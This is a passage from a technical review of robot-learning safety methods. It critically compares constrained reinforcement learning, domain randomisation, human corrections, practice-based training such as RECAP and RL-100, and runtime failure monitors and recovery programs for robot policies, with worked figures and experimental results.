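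The accumulated cost was 83.58% lower than with the best earlier method, and the success rate was 3.85% higher. The higher success rate matters because a robot can reduce its collisions by doing less. This is good evidence that constraints help VLAs in homes like the simulated ones. About a sixth of the cost still remained, and an average doesn't show whether it came from rare accidents across all situations or from a few situations that the policy handles badly.

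### A constrained learner against an override

Developers can instead train the robot to maximize reward and have a second program replace dangerous actions while the robot runs. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) compared such an override with a Lagrangian learner in *Learning When to Act*. They invented the override method, so they had an interest in its success.

The experiments used three simulated balancing tasks: an upright pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane. The policy chose both a command and how long to hold it before observing again, up to 0.4 s for the pendulum and 0.32 s for the others. It earned extra reward for long intervals, which save computation and communication but leave less time to correct errors.

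Both learners used the same warning signal, a prediction that the tilt would exceed a limit by the next decision. For the override method, this signal made a conventional backup controller take over. For the Lagrangian learner, it only added to a cost with a budget of 1%. The researchers trained each learner with three random seeds and evaluated every policy in 100 runs. A hard violation is a time step at which the tilt actually exceeds the limit. With the override, Haroon and colleagues report no hard violations on any of the three tasks. The Lagrangian learner's results were:

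| Task | Hard violations, best checkpoint | Hard violations, end of training | Mean interval at best checkpoint (override method in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.95% | 43.49% | 0.304 s (0.385 s) |
| Cart-pole | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.149 s (0.308 s) |
| Planar quadrotor | 35.40% | 59.35% | 0.188 s (0.281 s) |

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training, and the best one had the highest average reward per step. The percentages are shares of time steps, not of runs, and most of these violations were not crashes. The quadrotor's limit was 9.6°, but a run ended only at 30°. For the cart-pole, both angles were 12°, so a run stopped almost as soon as a violation occurred. This helps explain why the percentage was only 0.26% at the end of training, even though the policy kept dropping the pole and many runs ended early.

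On the quadrotor, the algorithm failed to satisfy its expected-cost constraint. The warning signal fired on about 35% of steps at the best checkpoint, against a budget of 1%, so the result does not show what such a constraint permits when it is met. On the pendulum, the standard deviation across the three seeds at the end of training was 48.55 percentage points, larger than the average, so the outcome depended greatly on the random seed.

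A different learning algorithm may avoid this failure. Haroon and colleagues also tested a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, using an algorithm designed for continuous commands. In this test, the Lagrangian version had no hard violations either, and its intervals were slightly longer than the override method's (about 0.31 s compared with 0.302 s).

The paper describes the override's zero in the main comparison as true "by construction", which is a stronger claim than it proves. The proof covers a simplified, linear model of each robot and shows that a quantity similar to energy does not increase while the backup controller is active. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the tilt can still grow for a while as this quantity falls. The zeros are therefore a strong experimental result, not a consequence of the theorem. The three-dimensional quadrotor does not even meet the theorem's condition.

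### Keeping every policy in training within its limit

The best counterexample to the view that constrained training is purely heuristic comes from Mestres and colleagues. Their method, RSGF-RL (reinforcement learning based on the robust safe gradient flow), checks each update of the policy before applying it. Let θ be the list of the network's adjustable parameters, and let V(θ) be the expected constraint value of the resulting policy, defined so that V(θ) ≤ 0 means the policy is within its limit. An ordinary algorithm, here PPO, proposes a direction in which to change θ. RSGF-RL replaces it with the nearest direction ξ that satisfies

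a · V(θ) + ∇V(θ) · ξ + (b/2) · ‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

where ∇V(θ) is the gradient of V, and a and b are positive constants. If PPO's direction already satisfies this inequality, it stays unchanged.

A short calculation shows why this keeps the policy within its limit. The new parameters are θ + hξ, where h is the step size. If L limits how quickly the gradient of V can change, then

V(θ + hξ) ≤ V(θ) + h · ∇V(θ) · ξ + (L/2) · h² · ‖ξ‖²

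Substituting the condition on ξ gives

V(θ + hξ) ≤ (1 − ah) · V(θ) − (h/2) · (b − Lh) · ‖ξ‖²

For a small enough step, the last term can only lower the result and 1 − ah is positive. So if V(θ) is zero or negative before the update, it is still zero or negative afterward. This is an invariance argument like the one in the braking example, but the set here contains policies instead of robot states. It shows that training never leaves the set of acceptable policies, which doesn't by itself show that the robot never leaves the set of safe states.

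In practice, the algorithm has to estimate V and its gradient from a limited number of runs. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is within its limit, then with probability at least 1 − Kp, every policy over K updates satisfies V(θ) ≤ m. The developer chooses p, the failure probability for each update. The margin m combines the bias of the estimates with a sampling error that shrinks with more runs. The developer can tighten the original limit by m to compensate.

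V can represent different kinds of constraint. If it is the probability of leaving the safe set at some point during a run, minus an accepted failure probability δ, the theorem implies

P[ the robot stays safe for the whole run ] ≥ 1 − δ − m

for every policy in training. This covers the entire sequence of steps, but it does not extend to each single run. In the experiments, δ was 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone, so even a policy that met its limit exactly could be unsafe at some point in one run out of ten, or one out of twenty. The probability also refers to the conditions used in training, which here means randomised simulations.

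The theorem requires an enormous number of runs. One of its conditions is that each update uses at least 2nB² · ln(4n/p)/e² runs, where n is the number of parameters, B limits the size of each gradient estimate, and e is the accepted sampling error. For a modest network with n = 100,000, B = 1, e = 0.1 and p = 0.00001, this is about 490 million runs per update. Over 3,000 updates, the result would hold with 97% probability.

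Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments do not meet this condition or the one on step size, and that they have no tight bound for the bias. They also replaced the constraint on the probability of a safe run with a budget for discounted cost, because training tended to stall under the probability constraint. They prove that such a budget still implies a bound on the probability of a safe run, but discounting weakens it. For a 10-second humanoid run of 500 steps, with an illustrative γ of 0.99, the bound on the failure probability would be about 3, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

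The method nevertheless worked well in practice. The researchers trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl within posture limits, and a Crazyflie drone to reach changing targets among obstacles, some of which flew towards it. In simulation, RSGF-RL produced far fewer violations than PPO with the same task reward. The researchers also tested other constrained methods in the squatting task. RSGF-RL was safer than both CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, and it performed better than CPO and about as well as the Lagrangian version. The learned policies then ran on the physical robots without further training, and the drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

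When its conditions hold, the theorem gives a statistical guarantee about multistep behaviour, which is more than Amir and colleagues' 2022 description of the field would suggest. The humanoid and drone policies lack this guarantee because their training did not meet the conditions. For them, RSGF-RL is a heuristic method with good experimental results.

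## Experiments with varied training, human correction and practice

The methods in the previous section change what a robot's training rewards. Developers can also improve the experience the robot learns from by varying the simulator from run to run, having a person take over when the robot makes a mistake, or letting the robot practise the real task. Each method brings the training data closer to the situations the robot will meet in use.

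### Training in many simulated worlds

A policy trained in a single simulator may come to depend on its exact friction or lighting and then fail on a physical robot. With domain randomisation, developers draw these settings at random for each run, in the hope that reality will be just one more variation. Training then aims to

maximise E_μ[ J(π, μ) ]

where μ is the list of settings for a run, such as friction, masses, colours and camera position. J(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π under those settings, and E_μ is the average over the random draws. The policy doesn't observe μ directly. It has to act in a way that works for most settings or, if it has a memory, infer them from how the robot responds.

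Tobin, Fong and colleagues popularised domain randomisation in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017). They trained a network only on simulated images with random, often absurd, textures, and it located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 cm. OpenAI's robotics team applied the method to motion in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). A robot hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another until it dropped the block or ran out of time. The physical hand reached a median of 13 targets in a row after training with randomisation, compared with zero after training without it. The task tested multistep behaviour, because each turn started from the grip the last one had left. Mestres and colleagues also trained their humanoid and drone policies with randomisation.

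Because the objective is an average, a policy can score well and still fail under some settings. Suppose the simulator draws the deceleration of the braking robot from earlier uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6 m/s². From 1 m/s, the robot needs 1.25 m to stop with the weakest brakes. If it starts braking at 1.22 m, it collides only when the deceleration is below about 0.41 m/s², which happens in about 5% of runs. Training may produce this policy if braking later earns more reward. An invariant set for the weakest brakes would rule out these collisions, but neither it nor the random range covers an oil spill that limits deceleration to 0.3 m/s².

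### Taking over when the robot errs

In DAgger, the expert labels every situation the learner reaches. This is awkward for a robot arm because the expert would have to choose the right motor command for a still picture, perhaps 50 times for each second of motion. In human-gated DAgger, a more practical variant, an operator watches the robot and takes over by remote control when it makes a mistake. The policy is then trained on the recorded takeovers, so it learns to recover from mistakes it actually makes.

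*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, HIL-SERL, which combined such corrections with reinforcement learning. HIL-SERL achieved perfect success rates on a range of tasks, including some that needed two arms. The paper adds that the tests typically used short tasks and restricted the robot's movements, for example by limiting how far the wrist could turn.

Takeovers provide less information than the DAgger bound assumes. The operator labels only the situations that look bad enough to interrupt. If the operator takes two seconds to react, a robot that receives 50 commands per second has already carried out 100 of them without correction.

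Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence point out in *π*0.6* that a person taking over from the robot disrupts the run, and that even experts correct inconsistently. Corrections also do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. As the robot's T-shirt folding approached the speed of the human demonstrator, it became hard for anyone to provide useful corrections. The researchers therefore combined takeovers with practice.

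### Labelling actions by their results

When a robot practises, it usually learns whether it succeeded only at the end of a run, which makes it hard to tell which action caused a failure. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) gives the example of an espresso machine. If the robot picks up the portafilter (the handle that holds the coffee) at a bad angle, it may struggle to insert it into the machine several steps later. Training should discourage the bad grasp rather than the insertion.

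The company's method, RECAP, starts with a VLA of about five billion parameters. A second network, the value function, estimates from the camera images and the instruction how well the run is going. Each time step subtracts 1 point, failure subtracts a large fixed amount, and success adds nothing. For a run that will succeed, the correct value is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. Engineers train this network on past runs whose outcomes people have labelled.

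The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than the value function predicted. During practice, RECAP calculates it over 50 steps, about one second:

A(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(t+49) + V(t+50) − V(t)

Here r is the reward at each step and V is the value function's estimate. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and has an estimated 1,000 steps left, so V(t) = −1,000.

- If 900 steps remain after the next 50, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50. The robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps.
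- If the robot crumples the shirt and 1,200 steps remain, the advantage is −50 − 1,200 + 1,000 = −250.

RECAP attaches the text "Advantage: positive" to actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" to the rest. The developers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counts as positive. They label all human corrections positive because they assume the operator acted well. The VLA then trains on all the data, including the bad actions, with the label as an extra input. In use, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had this label in training.

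This procedure solves the portafilter problem only if the value function's estimate drops at the bad grasp. If the estimate stays high until the insertion fails, a later action gets the negative label instead of the grasp.

In theory, the new policy's expected total reward is also guaranteed to be at least as high as that of the reference policy that produced the data, provided that the advantages are exact and the network reproduces the resulting distribution of actions exactly. In practice, a network estimates the advantages, so they aren't exact. Even if both conditions held, a new policy could be worse than the one before it, because the reference policy is a mixture of human behaviour and all the earlier policies. The guarantee also applies only to the average over runs.

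### Laundry, espresso and boxes

The researchers tested RECAP on a fixed station with two arms and three cameras. Each task had a time limit:

- fold a T-shirt or a pair of shorts and stack it within 200 seconds;
- fold an item from a more varied set of laundry within 500 seconds, with a button-up shirt, one of the hardest items, as the test case;
- make a double espresso within 200 seconds without a critical mistake such as spilling the coffee;
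- fold, label and stack a cardboard box in a factory within 600 seconds.

For espresso, one round of practice consisted of 414 autonomous runs and 429 with corrections. The conference version of *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) compares the final policy with several baselines, including the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. On espresso and varied laundry, practice and correction roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour. On T-shirts and shorts, the robot already succeeded nearly every time, but it became faster. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

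More data alone could explain some of these gains, so the researchers also tried two other learning methods on the data from the T-shirt task. One was a version of PPO, and the other imitated actions in proportion to how good they seemed. Both produced far fewer successes per hour than RECAP, which is good evidence that the labels themselves helped, at least on this task.

The contribution of the human corrections is less clear. On the same task, Amin and colleagues found that leaving out the autonomous runs made the policy worse, but they describe the practice data for this task as entirely autonomous, so the comparison provides little evidence about corrections. Another experiment targeted a single fault, a collar that ended up facing down. After two rounds of 600 runs each, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. In the main text, Amin and colleagues attribute this result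 to autonomous practice alone, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists more than 600 runs with corrections for this experiment.

The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and, in a home that was new to it, folded unfamiliar laundry for more than two hours without interruption. Physical Intelligence gives the times of the espresso session as 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, which is 18 hours, and does not explain the difference. These sessions show that the robot can run for long periods, but not that every drink succeeded. If each attempt took the full 200 seconds, 13 hours would allow 234 attempts, and at a success rate of 90% about 23 of them would fail.

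### A thousand successes in a thousand trials

Lei and colleagues aimed for higher reliability with smaller policies, each trained for one task. Their system, RL-100, first imitates human demonstrations. It then alternates between practice on the robot and offline training on the collected data. During offline training, a learned model predicts the effect of each proposed policy change, and the algorithm accepts only changes with a predicted improvement of at least 5%. The policy then trains online for a short period, learning directly from its latest runs, to address the remaining failures. In most tasks, a person watches and presses a key when the robot succeeds.

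The eight tasks included pouring, unscrewing a nut, folding towels and boxes, and bowling on a tabletop. All the data collection together took less than 100 hours, of which human demonstrations accounted for 12.5 hours. On average, the better of two imitation baselines succeeded in 67.8% of trials. Offline practice raised this to 91.8%, and online practice to 100%. For five of the tasks, Lei and colleagues also changed the conditions without retraining the policy:

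| Task | Imitation | Offline practice | Online practice | Changed conditions, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 64% | 90% | 100% | 100% (different surface), 80% (extra objects) |
| Bowling | 80% | 88% | 100% | 100% (different surface) |
| Pouring | 48% | 92% | 100% | 90% (water instead of nuts) |
| Towel folding | 68% | 94% | 100% | 80% (new shape) |
| Box folding | 48% | 96% | 100% | 90% (new shape and orientation) |

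The 1,000 successes combine results from two versions of the policies. The standard version, which generates each action in several computing steps, succeeded in all 450 trials, and a faster version, which uses only one step, succeeded in all 550. The trials cover 15 combinations of task and policy version, most with 50 trials each. A policy with a perfect record could still fail some of the time, and the fewer trials it has had, the higher its failure rate could be.

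One of the eight tasks, removing a squeezed orange from a juicer, has no trials of the fast version. The demonstrations contained sudden jumps in the robot's pose, which the fast version made worse, so the researchers left it out for safety reasons. That was sensible, but it means the perfect record excludes a policy they already expected to be dangerous.

During practice, the objects started in different positions, but the surfaces and materials stayed the same. When these changed, the average success rate fell from 100% to 90% (last column of the table). This is impressive for policies that had never practised under such conditions, but a customer who relied on the original record would see one run in ten fail. After one to three hours of additional training with a new container, the pouring robot still succeeded only 60% of the time.

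People also pulled at the towels, pushed the boxes and turned the nut the wrong way while the robot worked. The policies succeeded in 96% of these tests on average. A juicing robot served visitors in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure.

### Pretraining on human activity

Generalist, a company founded in 2024, relies more on pretraining, the training a model gets before it learns a particular task. It pretrained its model GEN-1 on half a million hours of data, mostly from people wearing recording devices during everyday activities. None of this data came from robots, and the model then needed about one hour of robot data for each task.

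According to Generalist's *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, this raised the average success rate to 99%, compared with 64% for the previous model, GEN-0, and 19% for a model without pretraining. These averages match the results of just three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

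The company also reports that GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row and packed more than 1,800 blocks in a row without intervention. It doesn't give the number of trials behind the success rates. The trade press attributed the figures to the company, as in The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026). Neither that article nor the company's account mentions an independent test.

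The large difference between the models with and without pretraining suggests that broad experience helps. The difference between GEN-0 and GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because Generalist changed the amount of data, the training methods and the software that runs the model at the same time. The company acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99% success, and that some applications need a higher rate. At 99%, a robot that folds 20 boxes an hour would fail about once every five hours.

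### The case for practice and scale

Developers have a strong argument for these methods. The reward depends on the outcome of a complete run, so practice improves the whole run, including the robot's ability to meet the liveness requirement that it eventually finishes. A safety filter may keep a coffee-making robot from breaking a cup, but it does not enable the robot to make the coffee.

For much household work, nobody can write a usable specification. The wheeled robot's target is just a point on a map, but a formal definition of a well-folded shirt would have to describe where each part of the cloth should lie, for garments of every cut and size. A proof would also need a model of how the cloth moves. A person can tell at a glance whether a shirt is folded well enough, and RECAP only needs this judgement. Refusing to use heuristic methods for such a task would give the customer a less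 reliable robot, since no proof is available.

Practice on the physical robot doesn't require a correct model of the brakes or the gripper, as a proof does, because the data come from the real hardware and include the effects of any unmodeled wear and delays. The policy learns from its own mistakes as well as from demonstrations, and it can outperform its human demonstrators. In equal time, RL-100 completed 20 block-pushing trials, while the expert who provided the demonstrations completed 17.

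If this approach continues to work, reliability should increase as companies deploy more robots, because each failure can become training data. The collar experiment shows this on a small scale, since the researchers found a recurring fault and almost eliminated it without programming a rule against it. Generalist claims in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robot models improve predictably with more data and computing power, as language models do.

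### Situations and policies that nobody tested

This argument is most convincing for situations like those in which the robot practised. Amin and colleagues collected the practice data in the target setting and evaluated the policy there. This is a reasonable way to prepare a robot for one factory, but the measured success rate does not apply to a factory with different boxes or lighting. The sessions in a new home and a shopping mall are encouraging exceptions, although each was a single demonstration rather than a sample of homes or malls.

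The success rates also combine failures with very different consequences. Most failures in box assembly occurred because the robot ran out of time, which is rarely dangerous. A robot that failed equally often by dropping boxes on people would have the same success rate. Rewards for finishing quickly can encourage risky movements if the people who label the runs overlook those movements. Actions that GEN-1 improvises, such as reaching for a falling object, can rescue a run, but Generalist calls them "at times a liability" because customers also care about what the robot should not do.

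Further training can invalidate earlier test results. In each round of RECAP, the developers start again from the pretrained model and train it on the enlarged dataset, so the new policy is a different network from the one they tested before and may be worse in some respects. After the first round of practice on boxes, the robot succeeded more often but completed fewer boxes per hour. Its speed increased substantially only after the second round.

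Newer models can change even faster. Generalist advertises that GEN-1's successor, GEN-1.5, can adapt to a task with one to ten parameter updates on a few minutes of data. If a customer's robot adapts this way every morning, it no longer runs the policy that was tested the evening before.

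## Experiments with failure monitors and recovery during operation

A robot failure does less damage if someone notices it early enough to act. Developers therefore often add a monitor, a program that checks a policy as it runs and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. The monitor does not change the policy, so it also works with a VLA that its users cannot retrain.

At each step t, the monitor computes a score s(t) from the run so far and raises an alarm once the score exceeds a threshold. Its designers have to choose what the score measures and how high to set the threshold.

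### What a monitor can measure

Some monitors measure disagreement between several networks. Developers might train three policies on the same demonstrations but from different random starting values. The three learn similar actions for situations in the data, but training doesn't make them agree elsewhere. If they would send the gripper to points 2 mm apart, the situation is probably familiar, and if the points are 6 cm apart, it probably isn't. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) includes a monitor of this kind as a baseline. However, running three large VLAs at once takes a lot of computing power, and networks that learned from the same demonstrations can make the same mistake.

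Other monitors measure how far the robot's observations are from those in its training data or in earlier successful runs. An unfamiliar observation doesn't always lead to failure, as *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) points out. A new tablecloth may look very different without affecting the task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several distance measures on OpenVLA in ten simulated manipulation tasks. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that a monitor flags and the share of successes that it doesn't flag. One common distance measure scored 67.0% on tasks the monitor had data for and 51.3% on new tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

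Agia and colleagues' own monitor, Sentinel, looks for inconsistency between successive plans. A policy that outputs chunks of h actions and executes k of them predicts the remaining h − k actions again in its next chunk. If the old plan passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the policy may be about to hit it. A single pair of plans can be misleading, because a policy with some randomness may choose either of two good routes. Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance D between the two sets. The STAC score (statistical measures of temporal action consistency) adds up these distances:

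s(t) = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

where j is the number of times the policy has replanned. Because the score is a sum, slight jitter throughout a run can also trigger the alarm. But a robot that confidently puts the cup in the wrong place, or just stands still, can have a perfectly consistent plan.

For these failures, Sentinel uses a second model, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. It receives the camera images so far, a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is still making progress. GPT-4o, one of the models the team used, took 14 seconds on average to reply.

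A VLA's internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another, are available much faster. *SAFE* (2025) found that activations from failed runs tend to fall in the same region even when the tasks differ. Its researchers trained a small network on successful and failed runs to turn these activations into a failure score. Training treats every step of a failed run as a failure, which is often wrong. For example, a robot may pick up a carrot correctly and fail only when it puts it down. Park and colleagues' monitor, Hide-and-Seek, instead learns to give each failed run a higher peak score than the successful runs and to raise the score after the failure seems to begin.

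*Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) needs no failed runs. It fits a linear function that estimates from the activations what fraction of the task remains. The score is how far this estimate exceeds the fraction that should remain at that time. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half of the task should remain after 10 seconds, so an estimate of 0.8 means the robot is behind by 0.3.

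### Setting the threshold

A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one misses failures. Many of these monitors set it by conformal prediction, which needs only successful runs. Suppose the developers record 50 of them, note the highest score in each, and sort the 50 numbers. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the threshold is the number at position

⌈(50 + 1) × (1 − 0.05)⌉ = ⌈48.45⌉ = 49

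which is the 49th smallest.

Suppose the robot completes one more successful run, and this run is exchangeable with the other 50, meaning that every ordering of the 51 runs was equally likely. Its highest score is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in place 50 or 51, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/51, or about 3.9%. If the threshold were the 48th smallest score, the probability would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is too high.

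The calculation uses the highest score in each run, so the bound holds for the whole run, however many steps it has. This statistical guarantee limits how often the monitor raises false alarms during successful runs, but it does not guarantee that the robot behaves well. The bound also applies only to the average false-alarm rate over all the sets of 50 runs that the developers might have recorded. About 28% of such sets give a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 5%.

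Lower rates require more runs. A 5% rate requires at least 19 runs, and a 1% rate requires at least 99. With exactly 19 runs, the threshold for a 5% rate is the highest of the 19 scores, as in the surgical-robot experiments.

This procedure does not limit missed failures, because its calculation uses no failed runs. A monitor that gave every run a random score would meet the same bound and detect about 4% of failures. An alarm also does not mean that failure is 95% certain, although *SAFE* describes it as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate. If a robot succeeds in 990 of 1,000 runs, a monitor that detects 9 of the 10 failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate also interrupts about 50 successful runs, so fewer than one alarm in six is real.

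The bound also requires that future successful runs resemble the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several reasons why they may not, including changing surroundings, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors. Consecutive measurements from a working robot are also correlated, so they are not exchangeable. According to *SAFECAST* (2026), developers generally calibrate failure detectors only under the original conditions, although distribution shift is one of the main reasons to have a monitor. In a building with different lighting, the scores of successful runs may rise and cause constant false alarms, or the scores of failed runs may fall below the threshold. A retrained policy also needs a new calibration, because its successful runs may differ from those used to calibrate the monitor.

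### How many failures monitors detect, and when

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on policies trained for single tasks. Three tasks were simulated (pushing a T-shaped block, covering an object and closing a box), and one, tucking in a chair, used a real robot. Sentinel detected over 97% of failures, 18% more than either the STAC score or the vision-language model alone. The conformal bound limits false alarms from the STAC score, but not from the vision-language model. Since either part can stop the robot, the combined false-alarm rate may be higher than the chosen level.

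STAC performs much worse with some VLAs. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and STAC reached 0.477 on six simulated tasks with the VLA π0.5. In the *SAFE* experiments, STAC reached 0.85 on unseen tasks with one VLA and 0.48 with another. A detection rate therefore applies only to the combination of monitor, policy and task that was tested.

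Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how many failures were detected as a run progressed, using 300 successful and 300 failed runs of the same six tasks. The table shows the cumulative share of failures detected after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the run, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | 25% of run | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average time of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% of run |
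| SAFE, scoring steps separately | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% of run |
| SAFE, with a memory of earlier steps | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% of run |
| Robometer, a vision-language model, after fine-tuning | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% | 56% of run |

Even at the end of the run, when the outcome should be easiest to recognise, each of the four monitors missed 23% to 36% of failures. The version of SAFE with the highest final detection rate was also the slowest, and found fewer than half of the failures in the first three quarters of the run.

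These times also don't show whether a warning came before the damage. An alarm at 60% of the run is too late if the robot dropped the glass at 30%. The surgical-robot experiments use a better measure, the delay between the start of the failure and the alarm, including computing time.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested the probe on a physical arm. It worked well on block stacking (AUROC 0.87) but badly on pouring coffee beans (0.26), perhaps because a few spilled beans hardly change the camera image. This explanation is incomplete, because a probe trained only on other tasks reached 0.84 on pouring beans. These figures are uncertain because each task had only 20 runs.

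Park and colleagues' results on a physical arm are better. For tasks new to the monitor, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 91.4% in one group and 97.2% in another. But they averaged these results over false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%, so they accepted far more interruptions than Bhardwaj and colleagues. In simulation, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came close to the onset of the failure, which another AI model had marked on the videos.

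In simulation, Hide-and-Seek scored 84.3% and took about a millisecond per step, compared with 71.2% and 2.3 seconds for a vision-language judge. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge, because a negative verdict on any single frame made the whole run count as a failure.

The acceptable delay depends on the robot. At 1 m/s, a mobile robot covers 14 m while waiting for a 14-second reply, and 2.3 m while waiting for the faster judge. Both are fast enough to detect that a robot has stopped making progress on the laundry, but too slow to prevent a collision one metre ahead.

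### Actions that leave a way to finish

A program can intervene before a run fails, when the policy is about to choose an action that leads to a dead end. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ideal rule for choosing actions. Leaving aside its terms for reward and cost, the rule multiplies the probability that the policy gives to an action by the probability that the robot will finish safely afterwards if the same policy stays in control.

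Suppose a robot is stuck in a doorway behind a chair. Its policy gives pushing forward a probability of 0.6 and backing out a probability of 0.2. The robot never finishes safely after pushing forward, but it does half of the time after backing out. Multiplying each action's probability by its rate of safe completion gives scores of 0.6 × 0 = 0 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the robot should back out. A different controller might still get through even when the score is zero.

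No robot can compute these probabilities exactly while it works. The practical version, VICS-G, leaves the VLA unchanged and normally executes the action it proposes. It intervenes mainly when the proposed action repeats one that has just failed or that led to a collision. It then ranks the proposed action and the policy's 12 most likely actions by their probability under the policy, an estimate of their immediate safety, and a heuristic score for what remains possible afterwards, which does not estimate the probability of finishing safely. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently accurate score would select the best safe option among the remaining candidates, but they do not show that their score is accurate enough. The ranking also cannot prevent a dead end if the action that leads to it doesn't trigger an intervention.

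Researchers tested VICS-G on three kinds of task in simulated homes, each with two VLAs. One VLA was trained only for task success, and the other also received the SafeVLA training described earlier. Unsafe events such as collisions add to a run's safety cost.

| Task and VLA | Mean safety cost without VICS-G | With VICS-G | Success without VICS-G | With VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up, standard | 1.656 | 1.625 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
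| Picking up, safety-trained | 0.400 | 0.344 | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| Finding an object, standard | 7.965 | 3.385 | 78.0% | 75.5% |
| Finding an object, safety-trained | 1.120 | 0.855 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Fetching, standard | 15.052 | 10.779 | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Fetching, safety-trained | 3.465 | 3.006 | 57.0% | 55.8% |

The mean cost fell in all six settings, by between 1.9% and 57.5%, while the success rate changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. A simpler method that considers only the safety of the next actions reduced the cost by 36% to 88%, but lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Its cost was lower partly because some runs ended early with the task unfinished.

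The results give weaker support for looking ahead. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the heuristic score for later possibilities but kept the rest of the program, the cost rose in only four of the six settings. For the standard VLA looking for objects, removing the score improved both safety and success. Much of the benefit may therefore come from not repeating failed moves. The researchers also tuned the program on about 10% of the test runs. The program received information from the simulator, such as safety costs and the distance to the target, that a physical robot would have to estimate.

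Lowering the mean cost also does not always increase the share of runs without violations. In another fetching test, where random disturbances changed the robot's movements, VICS-G with feedback about these movements reduced the mean cost by 15.9%. But the share of runs that succeeded without a violation only rose from 28.6% to 28.9%, and almost half of the successful runs still contained at least one violation.

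### After the alarm

An alarm has no effect until the robot responds to it by stopping, trying again, making a new plan or calling a person, and each response can make things worse.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *ActFovea*) compared several responses to disturbances in 40 simulated tasks with the VLA π0. They delayed the camera images by three frames, laid a pattern over part of them, or gradually shifted the planned actions. Their own program, ActFovea, infers the type of disturbance, then tries to correct the images, checks the resulting plan, and slows or stops the robot if necessary. Each figure in the table is a success rate over 2,000 runs.

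| Response | No disturbance | Delayed images | Pattern over images | Shifted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 76.2% | 49.3% | 83.1% |
| Always replan sooner | 91.7% | 70.7% | 32.4% | 89.9% |
| Hold still while images seem out of date | 93.1% | 0.0% | 48.5% | 84.9% |
| ActFovea | 93.8% | 86.0% | 90.3% | 90.1% |

Under a constant delay, the robot that held still never finished, because its images never became current. Replanning sooner worked well against shifted actions, where fresh images showed the error, but it made performance worse when the images themselves were wrong. ActFovea did better because its response depended on the fault. However, Yu and colleagues designed it around these kinds of disturbance, so the results don't show how it would respond to others.

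Yu and colleagues also froze the camera image completely. ActFovea then stopped the robot in all 2,000 runs, after an average of two more actions. The researchers call this outcome "safe failure", but the term only means that the robot stopped moving in time. They state that they do not guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions.

Whether a stopped robot is safe depends on what it was doing. A robot arm holding a pot of soup can often freeze without spilling it if its motors stay on. If stopping cuts the power, the arm may sink and the gripper may open unless both have brakes. ActFovea repeats the last gripper command while the robot holds still, which keeps a closed gripper closed. This prevents a drop, but does not help if the robot has stopped with the pot above a hot stove and nobody comes for ten minutes.

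A walking robot may fall if it stops abruptly. In a simplified model, the robot is a weight at height h = 0.8 m on a stiff leg, moving forward at v = 1 m/s. To come to rest, it has to put its next foot down ahead of its centre of mass by

v · √(h/g) = 1 × √(0.8/9.8) ≈ 0.29 m

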